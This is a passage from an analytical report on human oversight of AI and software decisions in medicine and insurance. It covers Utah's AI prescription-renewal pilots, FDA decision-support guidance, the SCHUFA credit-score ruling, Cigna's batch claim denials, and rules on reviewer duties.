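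The 97 percent figure is the share of the AI's recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians agreed with. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the score but never lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, and had questioned 9 percent of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI on only 83 percent of its recommended renewals.

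The second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, which suggests that the first was often being cautious on points where physicians differ. The state told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That would be a good standard to meet, but a second review of only the disputed cases can't show that the AI met it.

When escalations are counted as well, physicians agreed with what the AI did in 848 of the 1,000 cases, or 85 percent. Of the 152 disagreements, 87 were escalations that physicians considered unnecessary, which take up patients' time but are much less dangerous than a bad renewal. To assess safety, I would start with the 65 renewals that the first physician wasn't ready to approve, about one in 11 of those the AI recommended.

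Before the pilot produced any results, the Department of Commerce had said that Doctronic's recommendations matched those of human doctors in more than 99 percent of cases, as Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reported. That number appears to come from a company study of 500 urgent-care video visits, which the safety plan cites. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of those visits, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81 percent. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug still suits someone. The website Human Progress later quoted a blogger who found the pilot's results "very reasonable" and cited the 97 percent figure.

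Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. They questioned enough of them that they can't all have been approving blindly, but they work for a company that needs a high rate of agreement to reach the next phase. The state has since started an independent evaluation. An independent reviewer would also need information from sources other than the AI, because Doctronic's physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate given what the AI had gathered. If the AI never learned that the woman was taking spironolactone, a physician reading its summary could agree with the renewal in good faith, and the case would count as a success.

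Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates. The AI office wrote that it was in no rush for the system to become less cautious. The goal of a looser setting would be to approve the 87 cases escalated unnecessarily while still escalating the 193 whose escalation physicians endorsed, but it would probably approve some of both. The earlier results would also become less useful, since they describe the stricter system. Accredited laboratories have to retest their autoverification after such a change, but Doctronic's contract doesn't clearly require retesting.

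### What a clean record can rule out

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. The more renewals there had been by then, the more reassuring this is.

Suppose each renewal has the same probability p of causing serious harm. The chance of seeing no harm in n renewals is

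(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p. When p is small, the answer is very close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. So if physicians saw no serious harm in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/250, or 1.2 percent, which is 120 patients in every 10,000 renewals.

The real rate is probably far lower, since most people who renew a blood pressure drug come to no harm, but the clean record covers too few renewals to show this. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without serious harm. If the state does count 250 renewals for each drug class, the overall upper limit falls to 0.13 percent, but the limit for blood thinners alone is still 1.2 percent.

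The rule also depends on somebody noticing the harm. A patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may not link this to a prescription renewal, and her own physician may not know that Doctronic issued it.

The bigger difficulty is that physicians reviewed every renewal in phase one before it went out, so a clean record reflects the AI and the physicians together. The cases where they disagreed are better evidence of what the AI would have done alone. Doctronic used a published scale to rate the risk in those cases as none, minor, or minor to moderate, which is encouraging, though the company was rating its own system. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system also found potential weaknesses. The AI office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops would block controlled substances.

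Phase two would provide the first direct evidence on renewals that no physician had seen beforehand. If none of 1,000 patients were seriously harmed, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm would be 0.3 percent.

In phase three, most errors would go out without any physician seeing them, before or after. If physicians review a random share s of renewals and k of that month's renewals are faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty renewal is

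1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Faulty renewals in the month | 5% sample | 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 92% | Over 99% |

If ten renewals a month are faulty, a 5 percent sample will probably miss all of them in any one month. Over three months, the chance of including at least one rises to 79 percent, but by then 30 patients have had a faulty renewal.

These figures also assume that the physician recognizes every faulty renewal in the sample. The primary care physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught about a third of the planted errors. If Doctronic's reviewers caught the same share, the chance of catching at least one of ten faulty renewals would drop to about 16 percent with the smaller sample and 29 percent with the larger.

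Doctronic could do better with the same number of physician hours by reviewing most blood thinner renewals and very few for vitamins. The contract calls for a "structured sampling approach", which seems to allow this. The plan also has a language model check every patient conversation, so physicians wouldn't be the only safeguard in phase three. However, the plan gives no figures on how many errors the model catches.

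### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and check for side effects and new interactions. Patients who keep refilling without this review, it said, may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

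The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and noted that 11 of its 14 members had signed a letter that should have come out of a public meeting.

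The state's answer is persuasive for phase one, when patients got at least as much physician review as many ordinary refills receive, but it doesn't address the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot. The complaint about consultation also had some merit. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly questioned several drugs on the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The AI office's experts had reviewed the list before launch and left flecainide on it. In May, after consulting experts again, the office proposed removing it. Joint approval like that required for standing orders in US hospitals might have exposed the problem earlier.

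The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, wrote to the board in June. It argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the AI can safely work independently, and that the renewals physicians questioned were a reason to keep physicians involved. It asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe, including evidence on whether the AI misses significant problems.

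The College also warned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Physicians who trust the AI too much will agree with it too often, which supports the College's point about agreement rates. But the same physicians would let bad renewals through, so the warning also weakens the case for relying on physician review. Doctronic could address both concerns by having some physicians question patients and decide on the renewal before they see the AI's recommendation. Their decisions would give a less biased comparison without any patient getting an unreviewed renewal.

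### Ordinary refills as the standard

Critics also objected that Doctronic isn't required to see a patient's medical record. In its May memorandum, the AI office considered requiring this and decided against it, mainly because ordinary refills get so little review. According to the memorandum, covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little attention to recent labs or blood pressure. Telehealth companies renew drugs for people whose records they can't see. Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. Requiring full records from Doctronic would hold the AI to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

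It is right to compare the AI with what patients would otherwise get. A clinic physician who signs forty renewals without opening a chart isn't protecting anyone, and patients who can't get an appointment may run out of their drugs. According to the memorandum, 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict records requirement could shut many of them out.

But the memorandum gives little evidence on how carefully clinicians review refills, and it acknowledges that national data are limited. It also doesn't show that careless refills are safe. If they harm patients, they need to improve, and a new system should aim to do better than match them.

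The memorandum acknowledges some of the differences. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know the patient's history. Past records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. The pharmacist's emergency refill is also meant as a stopgap, whereas Doctronic can supply 90 days of medication and then renew again. A physician working through a queue can open the chart if something looks wrong, but Doctronic's reviewer may not have one.

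The memorandum's main answer to these concerns is that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine lab monitoring. The list doesn't support this. It includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the memorandum's opening section gives as an example of a drug for which kidney tests matter. It also includes lisinopril, spironolactone and levothyroxine, whose dose physicians usually adjust using thyroid tests. The memorandum's other reason for not requiring records is physician review in phase one, but that review ends with the phase.

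The memorandum and the company both support their claims of benefit with an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their drugs as prescribed. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 percent of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions, and he counted patients who can't afford their drugs in that share. Faster renewals won't help those patients, or people who have the pills and don't take them.

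As a compromise, the office decided that Doctronic should recommend, on a patient's first or second visit, that the patient share their medical records or have a free video visit with a clinician. A patient who declines both can still get a renewal. The company records why patients decline, which would produce useful information about why people don't share their records.

The memorandum is stronger where it proposes rules for particular drugs, the kind of written criteria that the original plan lacked. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which make bleeding more likely, the system would ask about bruising, blood in the urine, recent use of painkillers such as ibuprofen, and planned surgery. A yes to any question would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last only 30 days, a physician would see the patient at around day 90 and twice a year after that, and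 current lab results would have to be on file. Patients taking prednisone long term would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter.

The office asked for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. Its safeguard for diuretics doesn't mention spironolactone, and the office proposed nothing specific for lisinopril, so the woman in the example would still depend on the system's general questions.

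The state's slides confirm that one drug, presumably flecainide, was removed from the list, which is consistent with Fierce Healthcare's later count of 191 drugs. The slides also mention better requirements for medical records and clearer procedures for certain drugs, without giving details.

### Legion and Nolla

Utah's agreement with Legion, which covers psychiatric drugs, is narrower and sets passing scores. According to a Utah Department of Commerce summary, Legion's AI renews maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or controlled substances. It must send the patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. This list shows what should stop a renewal, whereas Doctronic's thresholds are unstated.

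A physician reviews Legion's first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out. The required rate of agreement with the AI is more than 98 percent, which allows at most four disagreements. The next 1,000 requests are reviewed afterwards, and the required rate rises to more than 99 percent, which allows at most nine. After that, random samples are reviewed monthly. Doctronic's results would not meet the first requirement whether the state used the 91 percent or the 97 percent figure.

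With a passing score, the company has less room to argue that disappointing results are good enough, but 250 cases is a small test. An AI that physicians would agree with 97 percent of the time in the long run would still pass the first stage by luck about one time in eight. The score also puts pressure on the reviewer, who knows that a fifth disagreement would mean failure. A physician who approved all 250 requests without reading them would produce a perfect result, which is a good reason to plant errors among the requests.

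Nolla Health's pilot goes beyond renewals. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that its app can write a first prescription for adults with acne, based on photographs of the face and answers to set questions. The app chooses from approved topical treatments and doesn't treat severe acne. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

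A physician approves each prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week. Even if none of the first 100 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 3 percent, but an acne cream is unlikely to do serious harm, and patients can stop using it. Daily review also lets a physician correct most mistakes before they matter. Doctronic's contract sets no deadline for reviews in phase two, so a patient could take a blood thinner for weeks before anyone reviewed the prescription.

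In one respect, Nolla's AI has a harder task than renewing prescriptions, because it has to recognize mild acne and notice when a rash is something else. With a renewal, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's treatment recommendations in real cases. As with Doctronic, that figure doesn't show how serious the other cases were.

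On October 9, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had joined the program. Two more pilots, one from August AI for refills and one from Expect Fitness for pelvic floor exercise plans, had not yet begun. The state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals, so the board can now comment before a system is put into use.

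Nolla's pilot runs until October 5, 2027. Doctronic's original 12-month term ended on October 24, 2026, but the contract allows one extension of up to a year. The state appears not to have announced an extension or a move to phase two. If Doctronic's pilot ended in phase one, it would have produced no evidence on renewals that go out without a physician's review.

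## Legal tests for when advice counts as a decision

Utah could waive its own rules for Doctronic but not federal law, which regulates some medical software as a device. Whether that law applies depends partly on whether the software advises a clinician or makes the decision itself. Lawmakers and courts have distinguished advice from decisions in different ways. Under American device law, the distinction depends on how the software's maker intends clinicians to use a recommendation. The European Union's highest court has considered how much a recommendation affects the outcome. American insurance laws require a qualified person to decide.

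### What the maker intends

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. The exemption covers some "clinical decision support", which means software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, interprets the exemption in guidance that isn't legally binding. Under the current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software must meet all four of the law's criteria:

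- It doesn't acquire, process or analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing or the stream of readings from a glucose sensor.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a lab result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or gives that person recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the maker doesn't intend the professional to "rely primarily" on it.

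The clinic software that suggested renewing the woman's lisinopril could probably qualify for the exemption. It uses medical information, namely a blood pressure reading and a list of prescriptions, and makes its recommendation to a physician, who can check it against the chart. An alert that lisinopril and spironolactone can be dangerous together would also qualify, since FDA lists drug interaction warnings among its examples of exempt software.

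To make independent review possible, FDA recommends that the maker state which patients the software is for, which data it uses, how it was developed and tested, and how its logic applies to the patient on the screen. FDA also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected data. A renewal suggestion that followed these recommendations might tell the physician that the woman has had no potassium test since she started a new drug. The invented clinic's software showed only a good blood pressure reading, so its maker would have trouble arguing that it followed them.

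### What changed in January 2026

FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, was stricter about software that gave a single answer. Mondaq's *Developers Take Note FDA Issues Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance* explains that the agency associated single answers with automation bias, because a clinician who sees only one option may accept it too easily. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2022) pointed out that software giving a patient's risk score for a disease also lost the exemption. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics argued that FDA had added conditions that weren't in the statute and were holding back useful software.

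FDA issued new guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with another version on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the agency made changes of this size in the January 6 version without asking for public comment. The four criteria are in the statute, so FDA could change only how it interprets and enforces them.

| Software feature | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
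|---|---|---|
| Gives one specific recommendation | Regulated as a device | Still a device, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Gives a risk score for a disease | Regulated as a device | The same relaxation, where a single score is clinically appropriate |
| Supports a time-critical decision | Not exempt, because it isn't a mere recommendation | Not exempt, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its basis |

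The change for single recommendations makes some sense. Under the old approach, a maker could try to escape regulation by adding unlikely alternatives to the screen, which would give the physician more to read without making the patient safer. But someone has to judge that only one option is appropriate. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, yet physicians often have more than one reasonable antibiotic to choose from. For the woman on lisinopril, "renew" looks like the only sensible option until someone notices the spironolactone and considers a blood test first.

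FDA still treats urgency as a reason to regulate. It will not regulate software that meets the other criteria and predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless the prediction is for the next 24 hours. At a town hall in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official added that software would not always lose the exemption for predicting harm within 24 hours.

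FDA's treatment of time shows the main weakness of a test based on intended use. FDA considers how urgent a decision is, but not how many other decisions the clinician has to make that day. In its examples of exempt software, the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to study the basis for the advice. A 90-day renewal isn't urgent, so the software can be exempt even if the physician approves forty renewals in a few minutes.

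FDA could learn more by watching clinicians use the software. Its guidance says some makers may need usability testing to show that independent review is possible. When asked at the town hall what evidence would be suitable, the official said FDA had no specific recommendations but might ask for test results if it doubted that a product qualified. A maker can therefore provide everything a careful reviewer would need without showing that any reviewer uses it. The experiments with planted errors showed that the gap between what reviewers are given and what they use can be large.

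The official said that software built on a language model could qualify if it sufficiently enabled independent review. However, language models make the basis for a recommendation harder to judge. With the LDS ventilator program, a reviewer could trace an instruction to a written rule. A language model can produce a convincing explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer. The physician can still check whether the advice is sound by comparing the explanation with the chart and a guideline, but that takes about as much work as making the decision without the software.

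Doctronic's system fits the exemption poorly because it deals directly with patients, and FDA counts software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. Also, in the later phases of the Utah pilot, no professional could review the basis for a renewal before it went out. FDA may still not act against the system, because it has other policies under which it chooses not to enforce device rules for some software.

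### When a credit score is the decision

The leading European case on whether advice counts as a decision began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

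The claim mattered because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the lender made the only decision, and a human took part in it, Article 22 might not apply to anyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the view that only the lender made a decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

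The court applied the article's three conditions. First, there has to be a decision, and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. Second, the decision has to be based solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Third, the decision has to affect the person significantly, and here the court relied on the lender's behavior. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision.

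The court also relied on people's right under the GDPR to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. It reasoned that if only the lender had made a decision, OQ couldn't have demanded this information from SCHUFA, and the lender generally wouldn't have it.

The judgment doesn't ban credit scores, because Article 22 permits an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. The safeguards must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The German court doubted that Germany's scoring law met these requirements, because the law regulated how companies use a score but not how an agency produces one.

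In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked for real authority and found much of it at the credit agency, although the lender had the formal right to decide. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the law by having an employee sign whatever the computer proposes. It also means that SCHUFA may have little control over whether its score counts as a decision. The same score could be a decision at a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but advice at a bank that treats it as a minor factor.

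### How to prove reliance

The SCHUFA judgment gives no percentage at which a client "draws strongly" on a score. As the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) observed, the Court of Justice relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. It didn't examine lending records itself. In another case, the company could dispute such a description, and the judges would need evidence.

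Comparing applicants just below the bank's cutoff with those just above it is a better way to measure the score's influence than counting how often the outcome follows the advice. That count has the same limitation as an approval rate. Suppose the bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants just below the cutoff and 20 of every 100 just above it. The two groups should be nearly identical in other ways, so the score probably accounts for most of the gap.

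This would establish that the score affects the result, which may be enough under the SCHUFA judgment, but not that a loan officer examined anything. To establish that, an investigator would need records of which documents the officer opened and how often the officer departed from the score, or a test in which some files were deliberately given wrong scores. A rejected applicant has none of this information. The GDPR helps a little by requiring the company that controls the data to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles.

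In an earlier case, decided in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had been involved, but the court found that it hadn't shown their part to be much more than symbolic. The issue there was whether a human had really taken part, whereas in SCHUFA it was how much the automated score mattered. A court may need to consider both, since a company can have a careful reviewer and still let the score largely determine the outcome.

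European data protection authorities have given one of the clearest descriptions of a real review. Their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions call for meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines aren't binding, and they don't specify how anyone would verify that the reviewer considered all the data.

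The Court of Justice returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. Giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough, and a company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh the claim. The ruling strengthens people's rights once a score counts as a decision, but it doesn't settle how heavily someone must rely on a score before it counts as one.

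The same reasoning could apply to European clinics. If physicians approved almost every renewal that a vendor's software proposed, a patient might argue that the proposal was itself the decision. The consequences would be more serious than for a loan, because the GDPR allows automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and requires safeguards in either case. A vendor might answer that a renewal continues a physician's earlier decision, but this would be less convincing if the software had overlooked a new drug.

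### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Many US states require a physician to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the insurer Cigna had its physicians conduct these reviews.

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, had a $350 blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for it in a letter signed by a medical director, one of the physicians the company employs to review claims. According to company records, that director rejected about 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

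The system behind these refusals, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), used Cigna's list of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim's procedure wasn't listed for its diagnosis, the software marked the claim for refusal, and a medical director signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing fifty took about ten seconds. The records showed more than 300,000 refusals over two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

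At that speed, physicians spent about 100 hours on the 300,000 refusals. Cigna's internal targets allowed four minutes for each request to approve expensive care in advance, according to a later ProPublica article that PNHP, a physicians' group, republished. At four minutes per claim, the refusals would have taken 20,000 hours. Some medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do the job well.

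Cigna wanted the PxDx system because reviewing claims was expensive. Alan Muney, the physician who developed it, told ProPublica that the company had often paid small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. PxDx let Cigna refuse some of these claims instead, still without reading them. In 2014, for instance, Cigna was paying for every test of a certain kind of nerve function without looking at the patient's file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million.

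There is a case for treating unread approvals and refusals differently. An unread approval costs the insurer a few hundred dollars, while an unread refusal leaves that bill with a patient who may not know how to object. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Muney defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that the company had a right to refuse, including claims for unnecessary or harmful care.

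The PxDx list resembles a standing order, and Cigna might have defended it openly as a fixed rule about what it would pay for. But Cigna issued the refusals as medical judgements, each signed by a physician. If the signers examined nothing, as former employees described, their review was nominal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody lost care. Maryland's insurance regulator responded that if medical directors were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output, they would struggle to meet the state's requirement to be objective and flexible in each case.

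Van Terheyden's appeal suggests that a proper physician review might not have solved the problem. A second Cigna doctor considered the case and upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which only a test could have shown. Seven months after he had the test, an independent reviewer decided that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

### What the court has decided so far

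Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the order doesn't establish what Cigna's physicians did.

The most important part of the order concerns what counts as a physician's decision. The plaintiffs argued that a signature alone wasn't enough because their insurance plans promised that a medical director would judge whether care was necessary. According to Courthouse News, Drozd wrote that treating this promise as kept when a medical director "pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. Drozd allowed the plaintiffs to argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members,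 and let some of them pursue claims under California's unfair competition law. He dismissed their claims for the benefits themselves because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to payment.

Three of the six plaintiffs couldn't pursue the claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx refusals always produced a separate letter to the patient and that these three had no such letters. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often hid its use of the system, but they had no evidence. A patient usually can't tell whether a refusal came from a physician, a list or both, so a law that requires human review is hard to enforce without the insurer's own records.

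Cigna (2025) denies breaking the law and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". One of the three named plaintiffs left the case in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month, the two sides reported in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that they were sharing witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut. They proposed October 29 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027, so it may be a long time before it rules on whether 1.2 seconds can count as a review.

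### Do the insurance laws define a review?

When Cigna was using PxDx, California already required a competent, licensed professional to make refusals based on medical necessity. Senate Bill 1120, passed in 2024, added rules on software that took effect in January 2025. The law covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system isn't an algorithm. Software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

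Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes California's law as a ban on using AI to deny coverage. But insurers can still use AI to approve and sort requests, summarize the records and recommend a refusal to the person who decides. The law's effect therefore depends on how that person treats the recommendation.

Several states followed in 2025. Texas prohibited automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Arizona required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal on medical grounds individually. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, also require a physician or another suitable professional to review such a refusal before the plan issues it. In 2024, CMS told these plans that they could use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions but had to consider the individual patient. For example,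 a plan can't end someone's nursing home care only because software predicted how long similar patients would stay.

| Rule | Who must decide on a refusal | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 1120 | A licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Consider the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances |
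| Arizona, 2025 law | The insurer's medical director | Review the case individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| Texas, 2025 law | Not an automated system, even partly | The ban on automated refusals doesn't specify |
| Medicare Advantage | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise | Base the decision on the patient's history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes |

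The California and Medicare rules come closest to defining a review, because they specify what the reviewer has to consider. A physician who never opens the file can't satisfy either rule. Arizona's wording addresses reliance more directly, but because of the word "solely", a medical director who glances at one page of the record before accepting the software's recommendation could claim to have relied on both.

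None of these provisions sets a minimum time for a review or requires a test of whether reviewers would catch a wrong refusal. A minimum time would be a crude rule, since a simple billing error may take seconds to confirm. California requires insurers to open their software to inspection and periodically review its performance. Those checks could identify faulty software, but they wouldn't show whether physicians were paying attention when they reviewed a case.

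Medical associations have focused on the reviewer's qualifications. American Medical Association policy, quoted in Tyroch's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), defines a "qualified human" as a licensed physician trained to provide the same service without AI. This definition usefully excludes reviewers who couldn't recognize a mistake. But Cigna's medical directors were also physicians, and their training could hardly have mattered when they spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

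State insurance laws also leave out many patients because they generally don't apply when an employer pays its workers' medical claims itself, even if it hires an insurer such as Cigna to process them. These patients depend mainly on federal benefits law and the wording of their plans, which is why the phrase about a medical director matters so much in the California lawsuit.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

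Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include most systems for judging people's creditworthiness and some for pricing health insurance or sorting emergency patients. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

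This goes further than the FDA criteria because it places duties on the organization using the system as well as on its maker. A hospital that gave a physician forty AI recommendations to approve in a few minutes might struggle to argue that it had provided adequate support. But Article 14 mostly describes what overseers must be able to do, and a physician who can override a system may never do so. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias is also weak protection.

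The article's requirement is easier to verify for systems that identify people remotely from their face or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A second person won't help much if both trust the machine, but an inspector can at least check that two people recorded a confirmation.

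These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for uses the act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Until the duties apply, Europeans who want to challenge an automated score have to rely mainly on the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment.

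### A bill to let AI prescribe

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), introduced in the US House of Representatives that January, would remove the question of whether a clinician had really decided by letting an AI system qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs. The system would need FDA approval, clearance or authorization, and the state concerned would have to authorize it to prescribe. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is formally more cautious, since a licensed clinician's name still appears on each renewal.

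The bill at least openly names the AI as the prescriber. It would also require such systems to go through FDA review, which many advisory products avoid by qualifying for the decision support exemption. But the bill is short and doesn't specify how well a system must perform, which cases it must pass to a physician, or who pays when it harms a patient. FDA and the states would have to decide these.

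Some physicians want to prevent this kind of prescribing altogether. Tyroch's resolution, submitted to a section of the American Medical Association in March 2026, asks the association to draft model laws against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing or managing care. Such a physician review requirement would protect patients only if physicians actually examined the AI's advice, so its drafters would face the same problem as California's legislators.

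Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel have proposed a federal license for clinical AI instead. Bergman told Penn LDI that a system would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on the US medical licensing exams. It would then work under clinicians who reviewed its cases before it received a renewable license for defined tasks in a particular setting. In his example of a rural clinic, the licensed system could take a patient's history and recommend what to do next, but it couldn't prescribe without a clinician.

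## Whether the clinical checks suit AI agents

Hospitals, laboratories and licensing boards designed their checks for people or for software that follows fixed rules. An AI agent differs from both because it can act with no nurse or physician in between, as a closed-loop drug pump does, but decides what to do by interpreting instructions, as a nurse does. The table shows how well nine of these checks apply to AI agents.

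| Check | Assumption behind it | Does an AI agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved written rule | Staff will apply the text as the approvers understood it | Only where ordinary code enforces the rule |
| Closed list of actions | Someone who may do only a few things can do only limited harm | Yes, if software blocks everything else |
| Licensed executor | The person who carries out an order can recognize a bad one, refuse it and be punished for not refusing | Partly: an agent can refuse, but has no license to lose |
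| Authentication | The signer has time to examine the case | Not at the volume an agent can produce |
| Escalation | The executor notices an unusual case, and someone decides it | Mostly for measurable limits, less reliably for the rest |
| Sampling audit | The record of a case shows what went wrong | Only if the record includes the steps as well as the result |
| Periodic review | Little changes between reviews | No, because the model can change at any time |
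| Power to suspend | Staff can take over the work | Only while enough trained staff remain |
| Liability | Whoever pays for the harm could have prevented it | Courts and lawmakers haven't settled this |

### The right email to the wrong people

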